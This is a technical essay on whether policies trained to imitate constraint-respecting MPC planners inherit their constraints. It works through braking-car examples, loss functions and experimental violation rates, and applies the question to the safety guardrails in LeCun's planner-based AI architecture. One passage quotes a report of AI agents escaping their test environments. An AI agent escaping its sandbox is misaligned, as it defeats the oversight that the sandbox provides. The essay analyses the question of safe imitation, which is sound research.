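# Whether a policy trained to imitate a constraint-respecting planner inherits its constraints

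## Planners with constraints and the policies trained to copy them

A planner chooses actions by predicting their consequences with a model of how the world responds. It compares possible courses of action and takes the one that best meets its objective without breaking any constraint. Planning is slow because every decision requires solving an optimisation problem, so engineers often train a neural network to reproduce the planner's decisions and then install the network without the planner. The network is a policy, a function that turns the current state or observation directly into an action, with no search while it runs. Researchers call the network the student and the planner the expert.

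The planner follows its rules because one step of its computation rejects every plan that breaks them. A policy trained to copy the planner lacks that step. It may still follow the rules because it copies a system that did, but this isn't guaranteed. This is a practical concern for control engineers, whose machines can cause damage. It also matters for AI safety because Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, has proposed an architecture for advanced AI that puts the safety rules in a planner and also trains a fast policy to copy that planner.

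### What a planner computes

The state, $x$, is a list of numbers that describes the situation at one moment, such as a car's position, heading and speed. The action, $u$, is what the controller sets, which for a car is the steering angle and the pedals. The dynamics, $f$, give the next state from the current state and action: $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k)$. The cost, $\ell(x,u)$, is a number that is higher when things go worse, for example when the car falls behind schedule or jolts its passengers. A constraint is a condition on states or actions that must hold at every step, such as staying on the road.

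Engineers often write constraints as a list of linear inequalities. *Statistically Consistent Approximate Model Predictive Control* (2025) uses the form $H_x x \le 1$ for the states and $H_u u \le 1$ for the actions, where each row of $H_x$ or $H_u$ gives one limit. If the road's edges lie 2 metres either side of the centre line and $y$ is the car's sideways offset, the two rows give $y/2 \le 1$ and $-y/2 \le 1$. $\mathbb{X}$ is the set of states that satisfy every limit, and $\mathbb{U}$ is the set of permitted actions.

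Model predictive control (MPC) is the standard way to plan with these ingredients: plan a short way ahead, apply the first action, then plan again. Its uses include autonomous driving and power electronics, as *Learning Soft Constrained MPC Value Functions* (2024) notes. From the current state $x(k)$, an MPC planner solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_i,u_i) + V_f(x_N)$$

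subject to

$$x_0 = x(k), \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i), \quad x_i \in \mathbb{X}, \quad u_i \in \mathbb{U}, \quad x_N \in \mathbb{X}_f .$$

The horizon $N$ is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. $V_f$ estimates the cost after the horizon, and the terminal set $\mathbb{X}_f$ restricts where the plan may end.

A car travelling at 20 metres per second might replan every tenth of a second and look 30 steps, or 3 seconds, ahead. Suppose its sensors place it half a metre left of centre, with a sharp bend 40 metres ahead. The solver starts from a guess, usually the last plan shifted by one step. It runs the dynamics forward to get 30 predicted states, computes the objective to be minimised, and checks each state against the road's edges and each action against the steering and braking limits. Then it adjusts the actions to reduce the objective and remove any violations, and repeats until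 it finds no further improvement. Taking the bend at full speed would save time, but the predicted car would be off the road by about the 25th step, so the solver chooses a plan that brakes. The car carries out the first action and discards the other 29. A tenth of a second later it measures its state again and solves a new problem, which corrects for gusts of wind and errors in the model.

The planner acts as a function that maps a state to the first action of the best plan, $\pi_{\mathrm{MPC}}(x) = u_0^\star(x)$, which is why a network can copy it. The best action is not always unique, since two plans may tie (for example, passing an obstacle on the left or on the right). *Statistically Consistent Approximate Model Predictive Control* treats the solver's pick in such cases as a random draw from the set of optimal actions.

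### Hard limits, penalties and slack

The constraints above are hard, so the planner rejects any plan that breaks one, however well the plan scores otherwise. If a gust pushes the car over the edge line, the first state already violates a constraint. No sequence of actions can change that, so the problem has no solution. *Firing Rate Neural Network Implementations of Model Predictive Control* (2026), which builds MPC out of model neurons, warns that this can lead to unexpected behaviour. It therefore relaxes the limits on the state and keeps the limits on the action hard. That is reasonable because a controller can always choose a permitted steering angle but cannot always keep the car on the road.

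An engineer could instead drop the limit and add a penalty to the planner's objective, such as one that grows with distance from the centre line. This penalty doesn't treat the edge of the road differently from any other position. The planner weighs it against the other terms in the objective, so a large enough saving in time can outweigh the penalty for any amount of drift.

Slack is a compromise between the two. The limit stays in the problem, but each predicted state may exceed it by an allowance $\xi_i \ge 0$, so that $H_x x_i \le 1 + \xi_i$, and the planner's objective includes a penalty on the allowance used. Control engineers call this a soft constraint. How closely the planner keeps to the limit depends on the penalty. Suppose the planner minimizes $(z-2)^2$, which is smallest at $z = 2$, but the limit is $z \le 1$. A hard constraint gives $z = 1$. With a squared penalty $w\xi^2$,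 the minimum is at $z = 1 + 1/(1+w)$, which is 1.1 for $w = 9$ and 1.01 for $w = 99$, but never exactly 1. With a proportional penalty $w\xi$, the minimum is exactly 1 whenever $w \ge 2$.

The proportional penalty is an exact penalty. *Imitation Learning from Nonlinear MPC via the Exact Q-Loss* (2023) also achieves one with suitable weights on the slack. A planner with an exact penalty acts just like the hard-constrained planner wherever the hard-constrained problem has a solution, and still produces an action where it has none. With a weaker penalty, the planner will sometimes break the constraint even where a solution exists, and so will a perfect copy of it.

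Soft constraints also help when a policy will be trained to copy the planner. A planner with hard constraints has no solution for a car already over the line, so it cannot supply a training example there. *Statistically Consistent Approximate Model Predictive Control* lists among the advantages of its soft formulation that engineers can collect data beyond the limits, which adds data near the boundary, where it would otherwise be sparse.

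### The safe set

A system that satisfies a constraint now may be unable to keep satisfying it. For example, a car that can slow by at most 8 metres per second every second needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If a wall blocks the whole road 20 metres ahead, the car has not yet violated any constraint, but even with the brakes full on, it will hit the wall about 1.4 seconds later at roughly 9 metres per second.

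The safe set excludes such states because it contains only those from which some sequence of allowed actions satisfies every constraint forever. Formally, a set $\mathcal{C}$ inside $\mathbb{X}$ is control invariant if for every $x$ in $\mathcal{C}$ there is an action $u$ in $\mathbb{U}$ with $f(x,u)$ in $\mathcal{C}$, and the safe set is the largest such set. For the car and the wall, where $v$ is speed and $d$ is distance, it contains the states with $v^2 \le 16d$.

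A planner with a short horizon can leave the safe set while every constraint still holds, both now and in its predictions. If it predicts only one second ahead, then at 24 metres from the wall and 20 metres per second a plan to keep going satisfies the constraints, since the car will still be 4 metres short of the wall when the prediction ends. The terminal set $\mathbb{X}_f$ is meant to prevent this. If every plan has to end in a control invariant set, such as the states in which the car has stopped, then a valid plan now guarantees one at the next step, because the planner can reuse the rest of the old plan and add one more action that stays inside the set. As long as the model is right and nothing disturbs the car, a hard-constrained planner that starts with a valid plan always has another.

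### Why engineers copy planners, and how

A planner's solver has to finish before the next action is due. In *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025), the deadline is one millisecond. Exact MPC consistently missed it in simulation, but a network trained to approximate MPC did not. A solver may need many more iterations in one state than in another, whereas a network does the same amount of arithmetic for every state. Engineers therefore know beforehand how long the network will take, and it can run on a small, cheap chip. The slow planner runs in advance, on any available computer. *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation* (2026) applies this approach to planners that try to minimize the time a motion takes.

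The simplest recipe is behaviour cloning. Engineers run the planner, record the $M$ states that it visits together with the action it took in each, and fit a network $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable weights $\theta$ to the pairs. A usual choice of loss is the mean squared difference:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \left\| \pi_\theta(x_j) - \pi_{\mathrm{MPC}}(x_j) \right\|^2 .$$

Training lowers $L$ until the student's actions lie close to the planner's on the recorded states. This action-matching loss measures only the distance between two actions. The planner's actions depend on the dynamics $f$, the cost $\ell$ and the sets $\mathbb{X}$ and $\mathbb{U}$, but none of these appears in $L$.

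### LeCun's two modes

Most of this engineering concerns machines with a few state variables and limits that someone can write down. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper by LeCun (2022), proposes the same arrangement for general AI. It describes an agent with two ways of acting.

Mode-2 is the deliberate mode. A perception module estimates the state of the world, and an actor module proposes a sequence of actions. A world model, a learned counterpart of $f$, predicts the resulting states, and a cost module adds up their cost. The actor revises the sequence until the cost is low, then sends the first action or first few actions to the motors or other outputs, and the cycle repeats. LeCun says this is essentially MPC, except that the model and the cost are learned.

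The argument that the agent is safe depends on the intrinsic cost, the part of its total cost that is not learned. The total also includes a trainable critic, which predicts future values of the intrinsic cost. The intrinsic cost is a weighted sum of terms for basic drives, including terms that "implement safety guardrails". LeCun argues that it has to be immutable to prevent an "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". He would let another module, the configurator, reweight the cost terms to suit the task, but he cautions that doing this to the intrinsic cost in complex ways could make the agent's drives, including the guardrails, difficult to control.

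The 2022 design treats guardrails as terms in a weighted sum, which makes them penalties, so an agent could in principle cross one if doing so improved its task performance enough. LeCun's later wording is firmer but does not quite settle whether guardrails are hard constraints. The slides of a Harvard lecture by LeCun (2024), *Objective-Driven AI*, separate the guardrails from the task objective, call them "immutable objective terms that ensure safety", and apply them to every state of the predicted trajectory. However, the agent still minimises all the objectives together. AMI Labs, which LeCun now chairs, describes agents that plan "to accomplish a task, subject to safety guardrails". In an optimisation problem, "subject to" introduces a hard constraint, but one phrase on a company's website is weak evidence of what its engineers will build.

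The Harvard slides also contain the proposal's best-known slogan, that such systems are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning means further training on examples of the wanted behaviour. LeCun repeated the slogan in Paris in February 2025, in a talk partly transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, where he contrasted such systems with large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting networks behind chatbots. In a conversation published as LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he says that developers can fine-tune for the common questions, but many rarer ones always remain outside the training set, and the answers to those turn to nonsense. A planner avoids this because it works out each new case by search. LeCun also blames design for recent failures of AI agents. Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*,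 quotes him as saying that incidents in which agents got out of their test environments were "totally preventable" and that the environments were "leaky and horribly designed".

In Mode-1, the fast way of acting, a policy module turns the estimated state directly into an action. The cost module scores the current state and stores the score in memory, but the agent uses neither the cost module nor the world model to choose the action. LeCun wants this mode because planning is demanding. The agent has a single world model, which can serve only one task at a time, while many policy modules can run at once.

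To train a policy module, the agent first solves a task in Mode-2, which yields a sequence of optimal actions. It then adjusts the module to minimise a divergence between the module's output and the optimal action at each step. If the divergence is squared distance, this is the behaviour cloning loss above. LeCun describes the result as a skill "compiled" into a reactive policy that no longer needs careful planning.

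LeCun gives the trained module two uses, with very different implications for safety. In the first, the module supplies an initial guess for Mode-2 to improve. It proposes an action, the world model predicts the next state, and the two repeat this until they have a whole sequence. The planner still evaluates the guardrails before the system acts, so a poor guess mainly slows planning. In the second, the module runs alone. Unless engineers add a check at run time, such as a safety filter that replaces unsafe actions, nothing computes whether an action would break a guardrail. The module also learns by supervised training on a finite set of examples, which is what LeCun objects to in fine-tuned LLMs. The planner respects its guardrails by design, but whether the same is true of the policy trained to copy it depends on what the copying preserves.

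Critics have mostly focused on the planner itself. *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make a highly capable agent controllable. That may well be right, but even if the planner's guardrails were flawless, a policy trained to copy it might not inherit them.

*Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023), a review, calls basic imitation learning unsuitable for safety-critical systems because it does not guarantee that the copy will respect the constraints. The lack of a guarantee does not prove that the copy will fail. In the hardware experiments in *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool*, the copied controller satisfied its constraints on the physical tool. If a planner satisfies its constraints,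 under what conditions will a student that learns from the planner's actions, and then runs without it, satisfy them too?

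## What it means for a constraint to transfer

Whether a policy inherits its planner's constraints depends on what counts as satisfying them. A policy that acts safely in every state the planner recorded can still crash in a state the planner never recorded, and one that drives safely for years can crash the first time someone changes a constraint.

A small example keeps these cases apart. A car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a wall 10 metres away, and its brakes can slow it by up to 8 m/s². The planner's one constraint is that the car must not pass the wall. Its cost is the hardest braking it uses, so it picks the gentlest steady braking that stops the car in time. A car at speed $v$ that brakes at $a$ stops after $v^2/2a$ metres, so with $d$ metres left the planner brakes at

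$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d} = \frac{10^2}{2 \times 10} = 5 \text{ m/s}^2 .$$

Two seconds later the car stops exactly at the wall. The planner replans every tenth of a second and gets 5 each time, because $v^2$ and $d$ shrink in proportion. The recording of this stop pairs 20 different states with the same action, so a network that always outputs 5 has a training loss of zero.

### Four claims

"The student inherits the constraint" can mean any of the following:

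1. Its actions are allowed in the states the planner visited.
2. It keeps the constraint in closed loop, from the usual starting states.
3. The planner's proof of safety covers it.
4. When the constraint changes, its behaviour changes accordingly.

Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, count an action as safe only if the next state is still in the safe set, which for this car is $v^2 \le 16d$. An action that avoids a crash in the next tenth of a second is still unsafe if it takes the car outside this set.

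A claim of closed-loop safety must also specify how strictly the constraint has to hold. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates constraints that hold on average from constraints that hold with probability 1. If the rule is an average of at most 0.01 collisions per run, a car that hits the wall once in a hundred runs obeys it. A constraint that must hold at every step permits no collisions. Because experiments cover only a finite number of runs, they can't prove that a policy always satisfies the stricter constraint, though a single violation shows that it doesn't.

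### Allowed actions do not guarantee a safe drive

A student that brakes at 4 m/s² in the first recorded state and at 5 m/s² everywhere else passes the first test. Braking at 4 m/s² is allowed in the first state because a tenth of a second later the car is travelling at 9.6 m/s with 9.02 metres left, and full braking would stop it in 5.76 metres. In the other 19 recorded states, the student does exactly what the planner did.

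But the car is now in a state the planner never visited. The planner would brake at 5.11 m/s² here. The student keeps braking at 5 m/s², would need 9.22 metres to stop, and hits the wall at 1.4 m/s.

Cao and Borrelli prove that, under certain assumptions, their training method brings a student's actions into the safe set on the training states. They add in a footnote that staying safe over time also requires a safe action in every state the student visits. In their racing experiment, they put a safety filter on a planner that drives a simulated car round a track, and the filter removed all of the planner's violations. They then trained a network on the filtered actions. Running alone, the network still broke the track limits in 24 of 360 episodes. Safe examples were therefore not enough to make the network safe, though its violations may not all come from visiting states outside the training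 set, because it also failed to fit every safe action exactly.

The implication fails in the other direction too. A student that brakes at 6 m/s² throughout its run stops 1.67 metres short of the wall. Its policy could release the brakes in the states closer to the wall that the planner passes through, and this would never show up in the student's runs because it never reaches those states.

### A safe drive does not bring the planner's proof with it

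The student that brakes at 6 is safe from its usual start, but the planner's proof doesn't cover it. That proof assumes that the car carries out the first action of each valid plan, and the student carries out a different one. An engineer can easily write a new proof for this student, since its stopping distance of $10^2/12$ is less than 10, but that proof depends on how the student brakes, not on the planner.

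The planner's proof carries over to the student only if it allows for imperfect actions from the start. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) design a planner that stays safe when every action is wrong by up to a fixed amount $\eta$ in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*. The proof then covers any student whose error is at most $\eta$ in every relevant state. The braking planner stops exactly at the wall, so it tolerates no error toward softer braking.

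Checking every state is rarely possible, so Hertneck and colleagues check a sample. On a simulated chemical reactor, their network stayed within $\eta$ along the whole path in 99.87% of 34,980 trial runs. They conclude, with 99% confidence, that the network is stable and satisfies the constraints from at least 99% of random starting states. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, instead require a design in which the training states lie close together and neither the planner's action nor the network's changes too fast between neighbouring states. They stress that accuracy on the training states alone implies nothing about other states.

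The copied controller in *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* succeeded in 97.99% of 35,000 test trajectories. It also kept the hammer within its 12-millimetre position limit over 40 consecutive impacts. These results are good evidence of closed-loop safety in the conditions tested, but they do not prove that the limit always holds. *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents* (2026), which trains a policy to copy a robot planner, lists a formal certificate for the copy as future work.

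A student can also get its own certificate through comparison with the expert. *TubeDAgger* (2025) computes a tube, which is a sequence of sets, one for each time step, that contains the student's whole path with probability $p$. If every set lies inside the matching set for the expert, the student is as safe as the expert with probability $p$. This test is stricter than necessary. After one second, the student that brakes at 6 m/s² is doing 4 m/s with 3 metres left, while the planner is doing 5 m/s with 2.5 metres left. A narrow tube around the planner's path would exclude the student even though it brakes more cautiously.

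### A safe drive does not mean the student responds to a new rule

If the wall is moved 1 metre nearer before the car starts to brake, the planner recomputes the deceleration as $100/18 \approx 5.56$ m/s² and stops the car at the wall's new position. A copy's response depends on its inputs.

Suppose the student's only inputs are the car's speed and its position along the road, and that it copied the original stop perfectly. Moving the wall changes neither input, so the student still brakes at 5 and hits the wall at 3.2 m/s. It was safe in closed loop until the wall moved.

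If the student's input includes the distance to the wall, the change puts the car in a new state, 9 metres away at 10 m/s, while the rule is still "do not pass the wall". If the student was trained only on the recorded stop, its training data still contain only the number 5. A student trained on stops from many speeds and distances may have learned something close to $v^2/2d$, in which case it brakes harder. *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control* (2025) generalizes this by treating the adjustable numbers in the planner's constraints as extra state variables, so the network can adapt to them without retraining. However, *Safety Meets Speed* (2025) warns that adding parameters to the input in this way makes the amount of training data needed explode.

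Hose, Gräfe and Trimpe (2024), in *Parameter-Adaptive Approximate MPC*, train a second network to predict how fast the planner's action changes with each parameter, and use its predictions to correct the student's output linearly. For the braking car, the required braking at the original distance rises by 0.5 m/s² for each metre of distance lost, so the corrected student brakes at 5.5 m/s². It still hits the wall, but at 1 m/s rather than the uncorrected student's 3.2 m/s. The method assumes that the parameter change leaves the same constraints active and that the planner can tolerate small errors, but the planner in this example cannot tolerate them.

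None of this helps with a new kind of rule, such as a ban on stopping in the last 2 metres before the wall. The planner needs only one more line in its optimisation problem, but the student needs new training because it has no input that could represent the ban.

Whether a student stops before the wall is a poor test of whether it responds to the wall's position. The student that always brakes at 6 m/s² also stops before the nearer wall, because it was already stopping 1.67 metres short of the original one. When the wall is instead moved 1 metre further away, the planner brakes at only 4.55 m/s², but the student still brakes at 6 m/s².

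### Hard cases

Some planners violate their own constraints. If the braking planner is allowed slack with only a weak penalty, it might brake at 4.9 m/s² for a smoother ride and touch the wall at 1.4 m/s. A perfect copy would violate the constraint in the same way, so it helps to report a student's violations alongside the planner's. If the car starts outside the safe set, no controller can satisfy the constraint, so a crash from there isn't evidence that the copying failed.

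A student may also obey a constraint without inheriting it, because it never comes near the limit. If every run starts 100 metres from a wall and ends in a parking space after 50 metres, the planner would drive the same way with the wall deleted from its problem, so its recorded actions carry no information about the constraint. The student passes every closed-loop test, but those tests don't show how it would behave 10 metres from a wall. Engineers can detect this by running the planner with and without the constraint and checking whether its actions differ. They may differ in few states even when the task is demanding. In the racing experiment, the safety filter changed the student's action in only 6 to 7.5% of the states where training applied it.

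A student can be safer than its teacher without inheriting any constraints. In *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026), the teacher is a driving policy without explicit constraints, and the student contains a small planner that has them. With a weak teacher, the failure rate in closed-loop tests on the CARLA driving simulator fell from 24.5% to 18.0%, but the student only matched a stronger teacher. The improvement came from constraints that engineers gave the student.

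A plain copy can also seem to improve on its teacher, but that doesn't mean copying reliably reduces a planner's violations. Cao and Borrelli's unfiltered racing planner left the track limits in 31 of 120 episodes (26%), and its plain copies did so in 55 of 360 (15%). When Cao and Borrelli retrained plain copies from scratch on the data from one such run, the new copies violated the limits in 110 of 360 episodes (31%), more often than the planner.

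### The argument that constraints are lost

The case against inheritance has four premises:

1. The training loss contains only actions.
2. The planner's actions underdetermine its constraints, because more than one rule fits them.
3. The student's errors take it to states that are missing from the training data.
4. Nothing enforces the constraint in those states.

If all four premises hold, whether the student keeps the constraint in unfamiliar states depends on how the network extrapolates, so closed-loop safety isn't guaranteed. Showing that the student will crash would also require evidence that networks extrapolate badly and that the errors are large enough to matter. Refuting one premise defeats the argument but doesn't prove that any student is safe.

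Premise 1 is true by definition of behaviour cloning with an action-matching loss. Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025), in *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, criticise that loss for its "ignorance of constraints and lack of direction-specific penalties". If the planner brakes at 5.0, the loss penalises braking at 4.9 and at 5.1 equally, even if only one hits the wall. The premise fails for a loss that includes the constraints. *Imitation Learning from Nonlinear MPC via the Exact Q-Loss* fixes the student's action as the first step of a plan, lets the planner optimise the rest, and uses the resulting plan's objective value as the loss. On a cart that balances a pole, this cut the share of runs with a violation from 22.5% to 9.0%, which is still far from a guarantee. Both students trained with the same scheme for collecting states, so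 the change of loss probably caused the reduction.

The recorded stop illustrates premise 2 because it fits "stop before the wall", "stop 10 metres from where you started" and "always brake at 5". Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove a more general limit in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*. An expert that avoids crashes and an expert that avoids every state from which a crash is inevitable have the same best policies, so safe demonstrations cannot be used to distinguish the two rules. The premise would be false if only one candidate rule could explain the demonstrations, and moving the wall during recording rules out many candidates. The premise also does no harm where the student copies accurately, because a student that brakes correctly in every state it will meet doesn't need to have learned why the planner braked.

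Much therefore depends on premise 3. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that in some control systems the error of a smooth, deterministic student grows exponentially with the number of steps, which can happen even where disturbances die out by themselves. The result is a worst case and assumes that the learner doesn't know the dynamics. Engineers who copy an MPC planner do have a model of the dynamics, but plain behaviour cloning doesn't use it. The same paper proves that behaviour cloning avoids the problem if the expert's data spread widely enough over the possible states. Engineers can test the premise for a particular car by running the student, recording which states it reaches, and checking whether the training data already covered them.

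Premise 4 is false for some constraints. The networks in *Imitation Learning from Nonlinear MPC via the Exact Q-Loss* end in a function that squeezes every output into the permitted range, so they cannot exceed the force limit in any state, including states not seen in training. This function does not enforce limits on position. A safety filter can, but it has to stay on the deployed system because the student's own actions may be no safer than they were without it. A margin needs no check at run time. If the planner aims to stop short of the wall, the student will not hit it as long as its braking error stays below a known size in every state it reaches.

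## Why matching a planner's actions does not teach its constraints

The braking planner needs 5 m/s² to stop exactly at the wall, 10 metres away. A student that brakes at 4.9 m/s² needs 10.2 metres and hits the wall, while one that brakes at 5.1 m/s² needs 9.8 metres and stops in time. Both differ from the planner by 0.1 m/s², so both have a squared-error loss of 0.01, and training does not favour the one that stops.

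An action-matching loss compares only actions, so it treats a dangerous error like a harmless error of the same size. When the planner has two separate safe options, the loss is lowest for an action between them, which may cause a crash.

### Equal errors with unequal consequences

A student with a lower loss can be less safe. A student that always brakes at 6 m/s² has a loss of 1 and stops well short of the wall. A student that always brakes at 4.95 m/s² has a loss of 0.0025, which is 400 times smaller, but hits the wall at 1 m/s. Any steady braking below 5 m/s² ends in a collision, so no loss above zero is low enough to guarantee that a copy of this planner stops in time.

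An engineer could make the loss lopsided. *Predictive Machine Learning of Objective Boundaries for Solving COPs* (2021), which deals with predicting bounds for optimisation problems, defines a shifted squared error

$$L(r) = r^2\,(\operatorname{sgn}(r) + a)^2 ,$$

where $r$ is the prediction minus the target. With $a = -0.5$, braking 0.1 too softly costs 0.0225 and braking 0.1 too hard costs 0.0025. This suits the braking car because softer is always the dangerous direction. But steering too far left is dangerous near the left edge of a road and harmless near the right edge, so no single choice of $a$ works for steering. To find the dangerous direction in each state, the engineer needs the dynamics and the constraints, which are exactly what the action-matching loss leaves out.

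Imitation errors of the same size can also have different physical consequences in different states. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026), which trains a policy to copy a planner that steers a car, shows that a small error $\delta u$ raises the planner's objective by about $\tfrac12\,\delta u^\top H\,\delta u$. $H$ measures how sharply the objective curves around the best action, and it changes from state to state.

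That formula assumes that no constraint is limiting the planner's action. Steering slightly too far left is then about as bad as steering equally too far right, so a symmetric loss is reasonable. But when the planner's action is at a limit, an error in one direction breaks the constraint and an error in the other doesn't. Ignoring the direction of errors therefore matters most for planners that operate close to their limits.

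Cao and colleagues trained student policies to imitate an expert planner from camera images and speed measurements. They used plain squared loss, which penalizes an error toward a constraint no more than an equal error away from it. When the expert followed the centre line at 1 m/s, the student completed 50 laps in a row without a violation. When the expert raced, a student with the same architecture never completed more than 10 in a row. Racing is also harder to copy for other reasons, so the comparison doesn't show how much the direction of the errors matters. But in a version where the student saw the car's full state, they observed that small deviations at critical moments, such as a tight turn at high speed, could cause violations.

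The cart-pole experiment in *Imitation Learning from Nonlinear MPC via the Exact Q-Loss* is a cleaner test because its students differed only in their loss. In sample runs, the students trained on the planner's own objective matched the planner's actions less closely than the plain clones did. Yet they violated constraints less often. From the easiest starting states, they did so in 0.5% of runs, compared with 5.4% for the clones. From the hardest, the rates were 14.7% and 29.9%.

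### Averaging two safe plans

Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of the road, and from the same state the planner passes it on the left half the time and on the right half the time. Let $u=-1$ mean steering left, $u=+1$ steering right and $u=0$ driving straight into the obstacle. A student that outputs one number for this state has an expected loss of

$$\tfrac12 (u+1)^2 + \tfrac12 (u-1)^2 = u^2 + 1 .$$

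The loss is lowest at $u=0$, the action that causes a crash, where it equals 1. It equals 2 at either of the planner's own actions, both of which are safe. More data would only make the estimate of the unsafe minimum more precise.

The squared loss is lowest at the mean of the planner's actions in each state. The mean is safe if every action between two safe actions is also safe, which is true of many limits on speed or force. An obstacle breaks this condition by splitting the safe actions into two groups with unsafe actions between them, so the mean can be unsafe. *Behavior Transformers* (2022) attributes the problem to the assumption behind squared error that actions follow a bell curve with a single peak, when here they have two.

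Experiments have reproduced this failure. In *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023), a robot had to push a block to a target without disturbing an obstacle in the way. A policy trained by plain behavioral cloning on 100 demonstrations, half going left and half going right, learned to push the block straight ahead. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that a policy trained with squared error took the average route, which was invalid, on all four simulated navigation tasks and never succeeded. It also scored zero on a real surgical robot that could grasp a piece of tissue in two ways.

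The same thing can happen when the expert is an MPC planner. In *Diffusion-Based Approximate MPC*, Marquez Julbe, Nubert and colleagues (2025) copied a planner that moves a seven-joint robot arm around a spherical obstacle. Its solver starts from a random guess and finds a local optimum, a plan that no small change improves, so it can return different plans for the same state. In simulation, the planner never let the arm enter the obstacle by more than 1% of the obstacle's radius. The student trained with squared error stayed within that tolerance in 80.3% of runs, and a student that can represent several options did so in 88.5%. The second network was more than twice as large, so the loss may not explain the whole difference.

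A student trained with squared error doesn't always average the planner's options. Marquez Julbe and colleagues found that it predicts the most common option reasonably well when one option dominates. Machado and Antonelo (2026) note in *Diffusion-2BC* that a finite network may settle on a single option, even though the exact minimiser is the mean. Either outcome could be safe, but the loss doesn't ensure it.

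A planner that always gives the same answer in the same state avoids contradictory labels, but a student trained on it can still steer at an obstacle. If the planner passes the obstacle on whichever side of centre the car is already on, its steering jumps from $-1$ to $+1$ at the centre line. A standard network's output changes continuously, so it must pass through 0 somewhere, and in the states around that point the student steers at the obstacle. More training data can narrow this band of states but can't remove it.

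How often this matters depends on the task. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, compared squared-error students with students that can represent several options on 28 common benchmarks and found little difference on most of them. When they replaced the second kind of student's sampled action with the average of 64 samples, success on a high-precision tool-hanging task fell only from 80% to 76%. Datres and colleagues explain why. They estimate that five standard simulated datasets average between 1.0 and 1.2 separate options per state, so these benchmarks hardly test for averaging.

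*Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models* (2023) tested students on a real car following a road. At places where the car could be drawn towards a side road, a student trained with squared error had a swerve rate of 89%, against 33% to 66% for models that can represent several options. These rates come from only three places with three runs each. The other models swerved less, but the safety driver did not intervene less often overall, which the paper attributes to how little of the route offered a choice. Averaging between options may therefore barely affect a student's overall score and still cause a crash at a single obstacle.

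### Policies that can represent both options

The simplest remedy is to tell the student which side to take by adding "left" or "right" as an input. The average for each command is then a sensible action, but someone has to label the examples. An engineer could instead make the planner always pass on the left, but as Datres and colleagues point out for robot arms, keeping only one option discards alternatives that the system may need when something blocks that option.

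Other policies learn the choice from unlabelled data. A classifier divides the steering range into bins, which makes control coarser, and gives each bin a probability. A mixture density network predicts several bell curves instead of one, but the engineer has to choose how many. An energy-based policy scores candidate actions, so it has to search or sample at run time. A latent-variable policy uses a hidden code to select an option, and Datres and colleagues prove that too strong a penalty on that code during training erases the choice. Diffusion and flow policies turn random noise into an action over several steps, and each step requires another run of the network.

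These policies can still put some probability on the crash. A diffusion or flow policy is usually a continuous function from noise to actions, so if some noise gives $-1$ and some gives $+1$, some noise in between gives 0, which is the crash. A steeper function makes such noise rarer. On two simulated tasks with 16 valid routes, Datres and colleagues found that a flow policy covered all or nearly all the routes but succeeded in under half of its attempts. About half of the noise between routes led to invalid paths.

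The student also has to stick to its choice. If it samples left or right again every tenth of a second, it can alternate between them and drive straight ahead. Marquez Julbe and colleagues solved this by biasing each sample towards the previous action, and only the students with this correction ran smoothly enough to use on the real arm.

A student that can represent both options no longer averages them, but it still learns to match actions, and its training penalizes an error towards the obstacle no more than an error away from it. In the robot-arm experiment, the student that could represent several options still entered the obstacle beyond the 1% tolerance in 11.5% of runs. This fell to 4.9% when Marquez Julbe and colleagues had it propose 100 plans and chose one that avoided a collision, but that selection checks the constraint at run time.

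### Cloning a planner that never leaves the track

An action-matching loss does not account for constraints, so one possible solution is to give it only safe actions to match. Cao and Borrelli tested this in a racing experiment on an L-shaped track. Their expert was a racing version of model predictive control (MPC), and a violation meant drifting more than 0.55 metres from the centre line or pointing more than 90 degrees away from the track's direction.

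A safety filter sits between this planner and the car. It tries 57 candidates around each proposed action and returns the closest one that it can certify. To certify an action, it predicts 15 steps in which the car takes that action and then brakes while steering back to the centre line. The car has to stay on the track throughout, with 2 centimetres to spare. The filter added 0.05 seconds to the planner's lap time.

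The students were networks with three hidden layers of 128 units that took the car's full state as input. Cao and Borrelli collected the data with DAgger, so the student did more and more of the driving while the planner labelled the states the student reached. Each training run lasted 300 epochs and used up to 40,000 stored samples, and they repeated the training with three or six random seeds. Each trained network then drove alone from 120 starting states, for up to 12 laps or 80 seconds.

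| Controller | Episodes with a violation | Lap time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 31 of 120 (26%) | 5.171 |
| Planner with filter | 0 of 120 | 5.219 |
| Clone of the planner | 55 of 360 (15%) | 5.144 |
| Clone of the filtered planner | 24 of 360 (6.7%) | 5.189 |
| Weighted penalty, weight 0.1 (its best) | 21 of 360 (5.8%) | 5.136 |
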